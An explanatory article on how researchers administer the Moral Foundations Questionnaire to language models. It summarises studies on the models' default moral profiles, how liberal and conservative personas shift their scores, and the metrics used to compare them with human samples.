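# How personas and system prompts change language models' moral foundations scores

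## What does the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measure, and how is it given to a language model?

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is a survey psychologists use to measure how much weight a person gives to different moral concerns, such as preventing harm, treating people fairly or respecting authority. Researchers also give it to large language models and report the scores as the model's moral profile. These scores depend on the text that accompanies the questions. They often change when researchers tell the model to answer as a persona, such as a conservative, a Chinese citizen or an invented character.

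### Moral foundations theory and its questionnaires

Moral foundations theory tries to explain why moral codes vary so widely between cultures yet share similar themes. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 after reviewing work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, according to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023; WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). The original theory has five foundations. Care concerns the suffering of others, and fairness concerns equal treatment and just reward. Loyalty is about standing by one's own group, authority is about deference to legitimate leaders and traditions, and purity is about avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination. For example, many Brahmins in India consider it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's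 death, a purity rule that can look arbitrary to outsiders.

Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals. They call loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because they hold groups together. Older papers use double names for the foundations, such as "harm/care" for care and "ingroup/loyalty" for loyalty.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), known as the MFQ-30, has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. Fifteen are relevance items, in which the respondent rates how relevant a consideration, such as "Whether or not someone was cruel", is to judging right and wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The other fifteen are agreement items, in which the respondent rates a statement, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).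 Two extra, unscored items check whether respondents are paying attention. One is about whether being good at math bears on right and wrong, and the other is about whether doing good is better than doing bad.

A foundation's score is the sum or average of its six ratings. Suppose a respondent rates the three relevance items for care (emotional suffering, care for the weak, cruelty) 4, 3 and 5. The three agreement items for care are that compassion is the most crucial virtue, that hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst possible acts, and that killing a human being is never right. The respondent rates these 4, 4 and 1. The six ratings add up to 21 and average 3.5. The 2008 form uses the sum, out of 30, while most work on language models uses the average. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, add up answers numbered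 from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, so the same respondent would score 27 out of 36. The scores for all five foundations make up a moral foundations profile.

The MFQ-30 has known weaknesses. People's answers to items that measure the same thing should correlate, and psychologists usually want Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, to reach 0.70. In a sample of 840 Indians and Americans, Atari and colleagues found alphas of 0.66 for care and 0.64 for fairness. Critics also objected that "fairness" merged two ideas, equal shares and reward according to contribution.

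Atari and colleagues therefore wrote a new set of items, the MFQ-2, which has six foundations, with equality and proportionality replacing fairness. An equality item reads "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and a proportionality item reads "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money". Across 19 countries, the two scores correlated at only 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, so a person's score on one is a weak predictor of their score on the other.

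The MFQ-2 has 36 items, again six per foundation, which respondents rate from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). It omits the relevance items, which made up half of the old questionnaire. Those items had lowered the internal consistency of the scores, and some researchers had used them without the other half. Because the theory treats moral judgment as fast and emotional, several of the new items describe feelings, with openings such as "It pains me" and "It upsets me". This wording is awkward to use with a language model, and researchers still dispute whether either questionnaire is valid for models.

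Scores from the MFQ-30 and MFQ-2 are not interchangeable. A score of 3 is above the midpoint of the MFQ-30 scale but exactly at the midpoint of the MFQ-2 scale. The foundations are also grouped differently. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* groups equality with the individualizing foundations and proportionality with the binding ones, consistent with what Atari and colleagues found when they developed the test. A finding about "fairness" on the MFQ-30 may therefore correspond to two separate findings on the MFQ-2. The MFQ-2 improves comparisons between countries except on purity, where the items worked differently enough from country to country that Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing national averages.

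### How people score

Most comparisons between models and people use a finding from *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009). In four studies with different methods, American liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) describe the same difference in a study of 2,212 Americans, with liberals putting more weight than conservatives on compassion and fairness and less on loyalty, authority and purity.

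*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) reports group averages from a much larger sample. The table below gives its figures for three American groups, along with the norms for politically moderate Americans printed on the 2008 form and the averages of the Norwegian sample that Andersen and Dichas use. The last two sets were converted here to the 0–5 scale.

| Group | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
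|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US liberals | 3.68 | 3.76 | 2.14 | 2.12 | 1.37 |
| US conservatives | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 3.00 |
| US libertarians | 2.73 | 3.09 | 2.25 | 2.16 | 1.35 |
| US moderates | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 |
| Norwegians | 3.45 | 3.50 | 2.60 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

Conservatives' average scores on the foundations are all within about a third of a point of each other, while liberals average 2.4 points higher on fairness than on purity. The groups differ much more on the binding foundations than on the individualizing ones. Conservatives score 1.63 points higher than liberals on purity but only 0.65 points lower on care. When a model imitates a conservative well, its binding scores should therefore rise considerably and its care and fairness scores should fall somewhat, but neither should fall close to zero.

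These averages come from Iyer and colleagues' sample of volunteers, who visited YourMorals.org, a research website, between June 2007 and January 2011. Those who answered the questionnaire included 64,109 liberals, 13,537 conservatives and 8,539 libertarians. Most visitors found the site through publicity about psychological research or a web search, and over 60 percent of the American visitors were liberals. The sample is very large, but it does not represent American liberals and conservatives in general. The earliest respondents may have answered a longer version of the questionnaire, since the 30-item form dates only from July 2008. The questionnaire's formal validation in 2011 also used a large group of self-identified liberals and conservatives. *Mapping the Moral Domain*, a University of Southern California news article by North-Hager, gives their number as 35,000.

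Later samples are smaller and closer to national populations. The Norwegian sample has 1,282 members of a web panel, who answered in September 2021 and were somewhat better educated than the country as a whole. For the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues surveyed 515 Americans, 517 Ecuadorians and 517 Chinese in January 2021 with a pool of 71 candidate items, which supplied most of the items later selected. In May 2021 they surveyed 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 per country, with quotas for age and gender. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares ten American and ten Chinese models with samples of 515 Americans and 517 Chinese from this project.

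### How a model takes the test

A language model receives a written input, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To administer the questionnaire, researchers write a prompt that contains an item, the rating scale and an instruction about the form of the answer. Haslett and colleagues used the instruction "Respond only with a number from 1 to 5". Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the MFQ-30 to 15 models in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* and asked for a reply that starts with an integer from 0 to 5 and then gives reasons. Because the model writes its reply in order, reasons that follow the rating cannot influence the rating.

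A person fills in the whole questionnaire in one sitting and remembers the earlier answers. Costa and colleagues instead send the model each item separately, so that the order of the questions cannot affect the ratings. Andersen and Dichas likewise open a new conversation for every item. However, a model that answers each item without its earlier answers produces averages but no correlations between foundations. Among the Norwegians, loyalty, authority and purity correlate at 0.64 to 0.67, meaning that people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. Even a perfect match with the Norwegian averages would not show whether the model's answers are correlated in the same way.

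Presenting all the items at once would avoid that problem, but Andersen and Dichas could not get this to work with the six open models they tested. Only Google's Gemma 4 gave usable answers with both the normal scale (27 of 32 items) and the reversed one (19 items). Three models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave none. All six models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

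A model can also rate the same item differently when asked again, because software normally picks each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Many studies therefore ask repeatedly and average the ratings. Haslett and colleagues gave the survey 20 times in each condition. Costa and colleagues asked each item 10 times per persona, which comes to 30,000 requests per model for 30 items and 100 personas.

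The alternative is to read the probabilities directly. The researcher takes the model's raw score z for each digit, called a logit, and converts the six logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(n) = exp(zₙ / T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ / T)

Here n is a digit, the sum runs over all the digits on the scale, and T is the temperature. The item's score is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities, so the item only needs to be given once. If a model at temperature 1 gives probability 0.1 to the digit 2, 0.6 to 3 and 0.3 to 4, the item's score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2.

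At temperature 0.1, the setting in the main experiment by Costa and colleagues, the same model would almost always answer 3, and its score would drop to 3.0. Dividing the logits by 0.1 raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the tenth power, so an answer of 3 goes from twice as likely as 4 to about a thousand times as likely. Andersen and Dichas use the probabilities at temperature 1. Small differences in scores between studies can therefore come from temperature alone.

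Reading probabilities requires access that not every company provides. Costa and colleagues could get only the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI's interface, so they gave any missing digit the lowest probability on that list and found that this choice hardly mattered. Andersen and Dichas had a more serious problem with NorMistral-7B, a Norwegian model that almost always favored the digit 1 until they ended the prompt with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:". Other endings also worked and mostly preserved the order of the foundations, but they changed the scores.

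Some models decline to answer or write a paragraph instead of a digit. Costa and colleagues repeated such requests and then accepted ratings that appeared later in the reply. If a model still gave no valid rating for even one item under some persona, they dropped that persona from the model's results. Different models' scores can therefore be based on slightly different sets of personas, and the missing personas may well be the most objectionable ones.

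Haslett and colleagues had more trouble with a second survey, the World Values Survey, which includes questions on whether acts such as abortion are justifiable. Five of their 20 models refused some items in all 20 attempts, so they excluded those models from that comparison. When the prompt assigned a Chinese or American identity, they excluded only three. A persona can therefore change whether a model answers as well as what it answers. The probability method hides refusals entirely because it uses only the probabilities of the digits. A model that would most likely have begun a refusal still gets a score, calculated from whatever probability it gave the digits.

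### Where the persona goes

Chat models accept at least two kinds of input, system prompts and user messages. The developer or business running the chatbot normally writes the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and sets the model's role and rules. A person types the user message. Researchers can put a persona in either.

Haslett and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt, which begins with "You are from China" or "You are from the USA" and then tells the model to answer only with a number. The no-persona condition drops the first sentence but keeps the instruction, so it still has a system prompt. The user message contains the item and the scale and stays the same throughout, so any change in the ratings comes from the persona sentence. Andersen and Dichas also use the system prompt, with Norwegian descriptions several sentences long.

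To put a persona in the user message, a researcher might write "Answer the next question as a retired nurse from Texas would" directly above the questionnaire item. Costa and colleagues' wording, "You are roleplaying as the following persona", followed by a description and a question, would fit in either the user message or the system prompt. It tells the model explicitly that it is playing a role, whereas "You are from China" presents the persona as a fact about the model. Two studies of "persona effects" can differ in where they place the persona and in whether they call it roleplay, and either difference might affect how far the scores move.

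### How researchers compare a model with people

Researchers use a single number to summarize how closely a model's scores match a group's. The simplest measure, the sum of absolute differences, adds up the sizes of the gaps between the model's and the group's scores on each foundation. Mean squared error averages the squares of those gaps, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

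A general tendency to rate everything high affects both measures. A model whose five scores were each exactly one point above those of the American liberals in the table would rank the foundations in the same order as liberals do. But its sum of absolute differences from liberals would be 5.0, almost as large as the 5.2 for American conservatives. The corresponding mean squared errors would be 1.0 and 1.2.

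Cosine similarity treats two sets of ratings as arrows and measures the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It separates groups poorly on raw scores because all the ratings are positive. Liberals and conservatives, for example, have a similarity of 0.94. Haslett and colleagues therefore standardize first, subtracting the respondent's average from each rating and dividing by the respondent's standard deviation, the typical distance of the ratings from that average. This removes any general tendency to rate high or low and makes the result the same as an ordinary correlation. After standardizing, the similarity to liberals is 1.00 for the imaginary model and −0.29 for conservatives.

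Standardizing can also hide real differences. Libertarians have a similarity of 0.95 to liberals on the averages in the table, although they score almost a full point lower on care. Standardizing also magnifies small gaps between foundations when a profile is nearly flat, as the conservative one is. Haslett and colleagues reduce this second risk by comparing all 36 item ratings instead of a few averages.

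Mahalanobis distance, which Andersen and Dichas use, takes account of how people vary. Its squared form is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the model's list of foundation scores, μ the human averages and Σ the human covariance matrix, a table of how much each score varies among people and how the scores vary together. A gap counts for less when people themselves often differ in that direction. Care and fairness, for instance, correlate at 0.61 among the Norwegians. If only these two foundations counted, a model one standard deviation above the human average on both would have a d² of 1.2. A model equally far above on care and below on fairness, a rare combination among people, would have a d² of 5.1. Mahalanobis distance thus discounts a general tendency to rate high, because the foundations correlate positively in people, but only the standardized cosine ignores it completely.

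## What scores does a model give when no persona is assigned?

With no persona in the prompt, most chat models score care and fairness far above loyalty, authority and purity. Costa and colleagues also tested their 15 models without a persona, again asking each MFQ-30 item ten times. The table below gives the average ratings. The gap is the average of care and fairness minus the average of loyalty, authority and purity.

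| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4.50 | 4.33 | 1.82 | 2.33 | 0.83 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.50 | 4.72 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 1.37 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.02 | 4.88 | 2.17 | 2.40 | 1.37 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.50 | 4.82 | 2.92 | 2.48 | 1.35 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.26 | 2.35 | 1.83 | 2.2 |
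| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.35 | 4.97 | 2.82 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.17 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.07 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.12 | 4.83 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.28 | 1.6 |
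| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.3 |
| Average | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 1.9 |

Every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores both care and fairness above all three binding foundations, and purity is the lowest score for 11 of the 15 models. On average, the models show a similar pattern to the American liberals surveyed by Iyer and colleagues, but score about half a point higher on every foundation. The gap between care and fairness together and the binding foundations is 1.9 for the models and 1.8 for those liberals, compared with 0.9 for American moderates and −0.1 for conservatives. Because the models score higher overall, however, the average model is slightly closer to moderates (2.2) than to liberals (2.5) by the sum of absolute differences.

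The average hides large differences between models, even within one company's product line. GPT-4.1 scores 0.98 on purity, while GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in the same OpenAI series, scores 3.52. This 2.5-point gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap between American liberals and conservatives. The two models differ by only 0.4 points on care. Nano's five scores all lie between 3.1 and 4.0, so it barely shows the common pattern.

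GPT-4.1 Mini falls between the two on purity, which might suggest that the pattern is stronger in larger models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini also fit that idea, but Google's models do not, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a wider gap than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

GPT-4o Mini scored exactly 5.00 on care, so every valid rating must have been a 5, including the one for the statement that killing a human being is never right. A persona can lower this score but not raise it, because 5 is the maximum.

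### The odd profile of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores harm no higher than loyalty or obedience, more likely because it gave a valid rating for only a few items than because it considers harm no more important. This explanation is an inference from the published averages and their standard errors, since Costa and colleagues do not report how many no-persona ratings were valid. They count 24 failed rows for this model but do not break them down by condition.

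The table's standard errors fit differences between items much better than differences between repeated runs, which the caption gives as their source. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a fairness score of 3.83 with a standard error of 0.17. Five items rated 4 and one rated 3 would give that score, and their standard deviation of 0.41 divided by √6 is 0.17.

On the same reading, Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures are consistent with one or two rated items per foundation. Ratings of 2 and 4 would produce its fairness score of 3.00 with an error of 1.00, and ratings of 2 and 3 would produce its purity score of 2.50 with an error of 0.50. Care, loyalty and authority are all 2.00 with an error of zero, as they would be if each were based on a single rating of 2. Other ratings could give the same numbers, but if the care score were based on all six items, the model would have had to rate cruelty, emotional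 suffering and hurting a defenseless animal all at 2.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the MFQ-30 and six other questionnaires in English and Chinese. They told each model to answer as itself, from its "usual stable tendencies", and to reply with only a number or "N/A", and they tried each item up to five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 left only about 3 percent of all items unanswered and had nearly identical profiles across the seven questionnaires.

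Claude Sonnet 4.5's row is therefore better treated as missing data than as a flat moral profile. Excluding it raises the average care score from 4.11 to 4.27 and the average fairness score from 4.41 to 4.51, but hardly changes the binding scores.

### Moral vignettes and newer models

Models also lean toward care and fairness when they judge specific acts instead of answering a questionnaire. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In a care scene, a teenage boy laughs at an amputee on the subway. Clifford and colleagues published the scenes in 2015 with ratings from a sample of Americans, which Kirgis used as the human baseline.

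The models ranked the scenes roughly as people did. They judged violations of care, fairness and liberty (a sixth foundation in this set) more severely than the human averages, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity) less severely. The largest difference was on loyalty violations, which OpenAI's models rated especially low. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human averages.

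Some loyalty items in the MFQ-30 are about the respondent's own attachments, such as pride in their country's history, and a model has no country. This can't fully explain the models' low loyalty scores, because they also gave loyalty less weight than people did in the scenes, which describe other people's behavior. But the comparison uses only one human sample and an average of fewer than 20 scenes per category.

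Models from 2026 mostly show the same order. Shao and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released that year. On the MFQ-30, the models generally scored higher on fairness and care than on the binding foundations, and scored below the midpoint of the scale on purity. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and purity.

Andersen and Dichas found a similar profile in Gemma 4, using the Norwegian questionnaire. Its scores, converted to the 0–5 scale, were 4.50 on care and 4.55 on fairness, about a point above the Norwegian averages. Its scores on the binding foundations were close to the Norwegian averages.

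Qwen3-14B was an exception, scoring 3.45 on purity, more than a point above the Norwegians. The smaller Qwen3-8B also scored high on purity, and it scored below the human average on care. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports that a much larger Qwen3 model, tested on the English items, does show the usual preference for care and fairness over authority and purity. Either model size or language could explain the difference.

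### Earlier results from GPT-3 and PaLM

Older models looked more conservative. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues tested Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3). They asked each MFQ-30 item 50 times and kept the most common answer. The prompt included an example answer, and they varied its rating so it would not steer the results.

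They then compared each model with liberals, moderates and conservatives in three samples: 1,613 anonymous visitors to a research website, 7,226 American students and 478 South Korean students. For each comparison, they summed the absolute differences between the scores.

Four of the five models were closest to a conservative group. DaVinci2 was 1.23 from the conservative website visitors and 4.03 from the liberal ones. PaLM was closest to Korean conservatives, at 0.90, but Korean moderates were almost as close, at 0.93. Babbage and Curie were not very close to any group, and their nearest matches were 2.60 and 3.50 away.

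The exception was DaVinci3, which Abdulhai and colleagues believed OpenAI had trained with human feedback. It was closest to Korean moderates, at a distance of 1.82, and almost as close to Korean liberals, at 1.83. But even DaVinci3 was closer to the conservative website visitors than to the liberal ones.

This resemblance to conservatives may come partly from the measure. Because the conservative profile is nearly flat, a model that hardly distinguishes between items will look conservative. A model that answered 3 to everything would be only 0.5 from the American conservatives in Iyer and colleagues' data and 4.8 from the liberals. Andersen and Dichas found that three small models gave flat ratings that looked human on average but failed the questionnaire's attention checks. DaVinci2 ranked care and fairness first and authority last, but it weighted the foundations more evenly than later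 models do.

Among the newer models, DeepSeek V3 has a gap of 1.7, similar to a liberal's. But because it scores high on every foundation, it is closer to American conservatives (4.0) than to liberals (4.9) when measured by the sum of absolute differences. On this measure, 10 of the 14 usable profiles from Costa and colleagues are still closer to liberals than to conservatives. The change since GPT-3 is therefore real, though the distances may make the older models look more conservative than they were.

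### Why care and fairness score highest

The common profile could come from the pre-training text, from post-training, or from models refusing or answering cautiously on the binding items. No study in this area has isolated these causes by comparing the MFQ-30 scores of the same models before and after post-training, so the evidence is indirect.

Pre-training teaches models to tell the moral foundations apart. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models, which had only been pre-trained, with their post-trained versions. They recorded the models' internal activity while the models read short moral scenes, and found the direction in which scenes about one foundation, such as care, differed from the rest. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labeled as about care also lay further along that direction. In the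 base models, the labeled posts did so for all five foundations, though some separations were weak.

Post-training then strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for purity in Mistral-7B, and weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. But a model can recognize a purity violation without rating purity as important, so Yu and colleagues' results explain where the distinctions come from but not why care and fairness receive the higher ratings.

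Post-training is the more likely source of those ratings. DaVinci3's shift away from the conservative groups supports this, although OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through post-training and found that they were largely set by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later training on people's preferences between answers changed little with the usual datasets, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. With datasets built to have a wider difference in values, preference training could override the effects of fine-tuning.

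That finding complicates the common explanation that models score high on fairness and liberty because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) argues for this explanation by showing that models score higher than people on those foundations, but supervised fine-tuning on example answers could produce the same difference. Kirgis found that models from the same company tend to have similar scores, which could reflect either post-training or differences in pre-training data. Kirgis also suggests that models may score low on loyalty because it often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly.

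Further training can change the profile. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four models on insecure computer code, which contains no moral questions. In GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and, to a lesser degree, Qwen3, the lower foundation scores rose toward the top of the scale, which shrank the preference for care and fairness. Qwen3.5's scores still differed clearly between foundations. The experiment shows that the default profile is easy to disturb, but not which stage of training first created it.

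Refusals are more common on some of the binding items. Shao and colleagues got no valid answer for 26.7 percent of loyalty items and 21.7 percent of purity items, compared with 15.3 percent for the MFQ-30 as a whole. These figures include refusals, badly formatted answers, and replies that an item does not apply to an AI. They leave unanswered items out of the average, so refusals lower a score only if the model skips items it would otherwise have rated highly.

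Refusals do not explain the differences between models' binding scores well. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite left only 1.9 percent of items unanswered across Shao and colleagues' seven questionnaires, yet it has the lowest purity score in Costa and colleagues' table. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.8 percent unanswered and scored relatively high on authority and purity. If refusals caused low binding scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 would be more likely to have the lower scores.

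Caution is harder to rule out, because a cautious model may give a low or middling number instead of refusing. The average scores for loyalty and authority, 2.53 and 2.55, are almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. They could reflect reluctance to take sides, but American moderates score only slightly higher. Such caution would probably come from post-training. Costa and colleagues asked for a reason after each rating, and these reasons might help show whether a low rating for chastity reflects a judgment that it is unimportant or avoidance of the question. However, an explanation written after the number may not describe what produced it.

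## What happens when a model is told to answer as a liberal or a conservative?

A model told to answer as a liberal usually scores close to real liberals. A model told to answer as a conservative matches real conservatives less closely. It often scores higher than they do on the binding foundations, and in the larger recent studies it tends to score higher on care and fairness too.

### Early tests on GPT-3

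Abdulhai and colleagues put a single sentence, such as "You are politically liberal", before the MFQ-30 and compared the models' scores with those of liberals, moderates and conservatives in their three human samples. DaVinci2 was the only model that adapted to the prompts, while Babbage, Curie, DaVinci3 and PaLM did not move toward the matching groups in the same way. The table below gives DaVinci2's distance from the matching group, as a sum of absolute differences, before and after the political prompt.

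| Prompt and matching group | Website visitors | American students | South Korean students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 4.03 → 2.53 | 4.83 → 2.60 | 3.53 → 1.63 |
| Moderate | 1.48 → 1.48 | 2.98 → 1.88 | 2.88 → 1.58 |
| Conservative | 1.23 → 2.44 | 2.57 → 2.90 | 2.57 → 2.97 |

In every sample, the liberal prompt moved DaVinci2's scores closer to those of liberals, while the conservative prompt moved them further from those of conservatives. The model's default scores were already fairly close to those of conservatives, so the conservative prompt had less room to improve the match. But it also lowered the fairness score, and real conservatives care about fairness roughly as much as about the other foundations. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model had learned "a sort of caricature" of conservatism from its training data.

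Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, studied what models write rather than how they rate questionnaire items. Each prompt described a situation, gave a political identity (liberal or conservative) and stated that the act was moral or immoral. The model then wrote a justification. The 3,000 situations made 12,000 prompts for each of four models. Simmons counted the words in the justifications that three published dictionaries link to each foundation. The effect of the identity is the difference between a foundation's share of these moral words in the liberal justifications and its share in the conservative ones. For example, if care words made up 30 percent of the moral words in the liberal justifications and 26 percent in the conservative ones, the effect would be 4 percentage points.

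Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries give 60 such effects. Of these, 49 went in the direction that research on people predicts, and the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

OPT-30B, one of the four models, also showed some of the expected shifts even though Meta had only pre-trained it, so a model can learn to connect political labels with moral vocabulary without post-training. Another of the four was text-davinci-003, which Abdulhai and colleagues call DaVinci3. Its questionnaire scores did not adapt to political prompts, yet the OpenAI family it belongs to, GPT-3.5, showed the largest vocabulary shifts. A model can apparently change how it argues without changing its ratings to match. Simmons's task was also easier in one respect, because the prompt already specified whether the act was right or wrong.

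Newer models shift in the same direction. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave personas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and a large Qwen3 model and had them judge moral dilemmas. Conservative personas put more weight on the binding foundations, and liberal personas put more on care and fairness. Political ideology produced clearer differences than any other persona trait, including age, social class and country.

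### How close open-weight models get to real liberals and conservatives

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, tested whether 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could match people's actual scores. This is a stronger test than getting the direction right. Each model answered the MFQ-30 50 times under each of four conditions: with no persona, and with the sentence "You are a politically and ethically Conservative" or its "Liberal" or "Moderate" version. Münker compared the 2,400 completed questionnaires with the three human samples that Abdulhai and colleagues had used.

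Averaged over all 12 models and all three samples, the "liberal" models were a distance of 0.665 from human liberals, and the "conservative" models were 0.972 from human conservatives. The "liberal" models were closer to their human counterparts in each sample, at 0.46 against 0.85 for the website visitors, 0.78 against 0.95 for the American students and 0.76 against 1.12 for the South Koreans.

Münker calls these distances mean squared errors in the text but absolute differences in the table caption. The numbers fit the caption. For nine of the 12 models, the "conservative" distance is exactly 0.134 larger for American conservatives than for the conservative website visitors, and another 0.240 larger for South Korean conservatives. Average absolute differences change by identical amounts when the models' scores all fall on the same side of the human scores, but squared errors would hardly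 ever do so for nine different models.

These nine models probably all score above the human averages. In every sample, they are further from liberals than from conservatives. This would happen if the models rated everything very high, because liberals have lower scores overall. Llama 3 70B, for instance, was 1.495 from the American conservatives. If those students averaged about 3 across the five foundations, as the conservatives in Iyer and colleagues' data did, the model averaged about 4.5 out of 5.

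Münker interprets the poorer match with conservatives as a left-leaning bias, possibly from the training data or from post-training. But a left-leaning model playing a conservative should score too low on loyalty, authority and purity, and most of these models seem to score too high. The wording of the prompt may have raised the scores a little, because it offers six labels from 0 to 5 but then asks for "the predicted class (1, 2, 3, 4, 5)", which leaves out the strongest disagreement. Replacing every 0 with a 1 would raise a score by at most one point, though, and the gap is a point and a half.

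A few combinations matched people well. Gemma 7B was 0.177 from the conservative website visitors, and Mixtral 8x22B was 0.170 from the liberal ones. Larger models did not consistently match people better.

Münker also reports, for seven of the 12 models, how much a model's ratings of the same item varied over the 50 runs. The average variance was 0.150 with no persona, 0.184 for liberals, 0.237 for conservatives and 0.372 for moderates. Münker suggests that "moderate" is the most ambiguous of the three labels. This is plausible, but much of the increase for moderates comes from Qwen 72B, which had a variance of 1.122 with that persona. Without Qwen 72B, the averages are 0.157 with no persona, 0.156 for liberals, 0.258 for conservatives and 0.248 for moderates. In 8 of the 21 combinations of model and persona, the answers varied less than they did with no persona.

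### One-word labels and biographies

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, compared a political label with a fuller description of a person. They tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model with few safety restrictions.

In the default phase, the models received only the statements and instructions for answering. In the label phase, the prompt asked for answers from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme". In the biography phase, the models played 14 invented liberals and 14 invented conservatives. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues built these characters from traits that Pew Research Center surveys associate with each group in the United States. Liberal traits included living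 in a city, having a degree and having no religion. Conservative traits included living in a rural area, having no degree and being Protestant. One of the liberals is Sarah Kim, a 35-year-old atheist and urban planner in Seattle who organizes art festivals. One of the conservatives is John Davidson, a 61-year-old Protestant whose hardware store in small-town Iowa is losing business to larger shops.

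The table gives the average difference between the models' scores and those of the matching people, in points on a six-point scale. Positive numbers mean the models scored higher.

| Foundation | Default minus liberals | Default minus conservatives | "Liberal" label minus liberals | "Conservative" label minus conservatives | Liberal biographies minus liberals | Conservative biographies minus conservatives |
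|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.63 | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.16 | 1.13 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | −0.29 | 0.44 | −0.54 | 1.38 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.49 | −0.15 | 1.38 |

Five differences here have the opposite sign from the published table, which gives the "conservative" label's purity difference as −0.49 and shows the negative differences for liberal biographies as positive. Only the signs used here are consistent with the published comparisons between the default, label and biography phases. They also fit Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' description of liberal personas as undershooting and conservative personas as overshooting.

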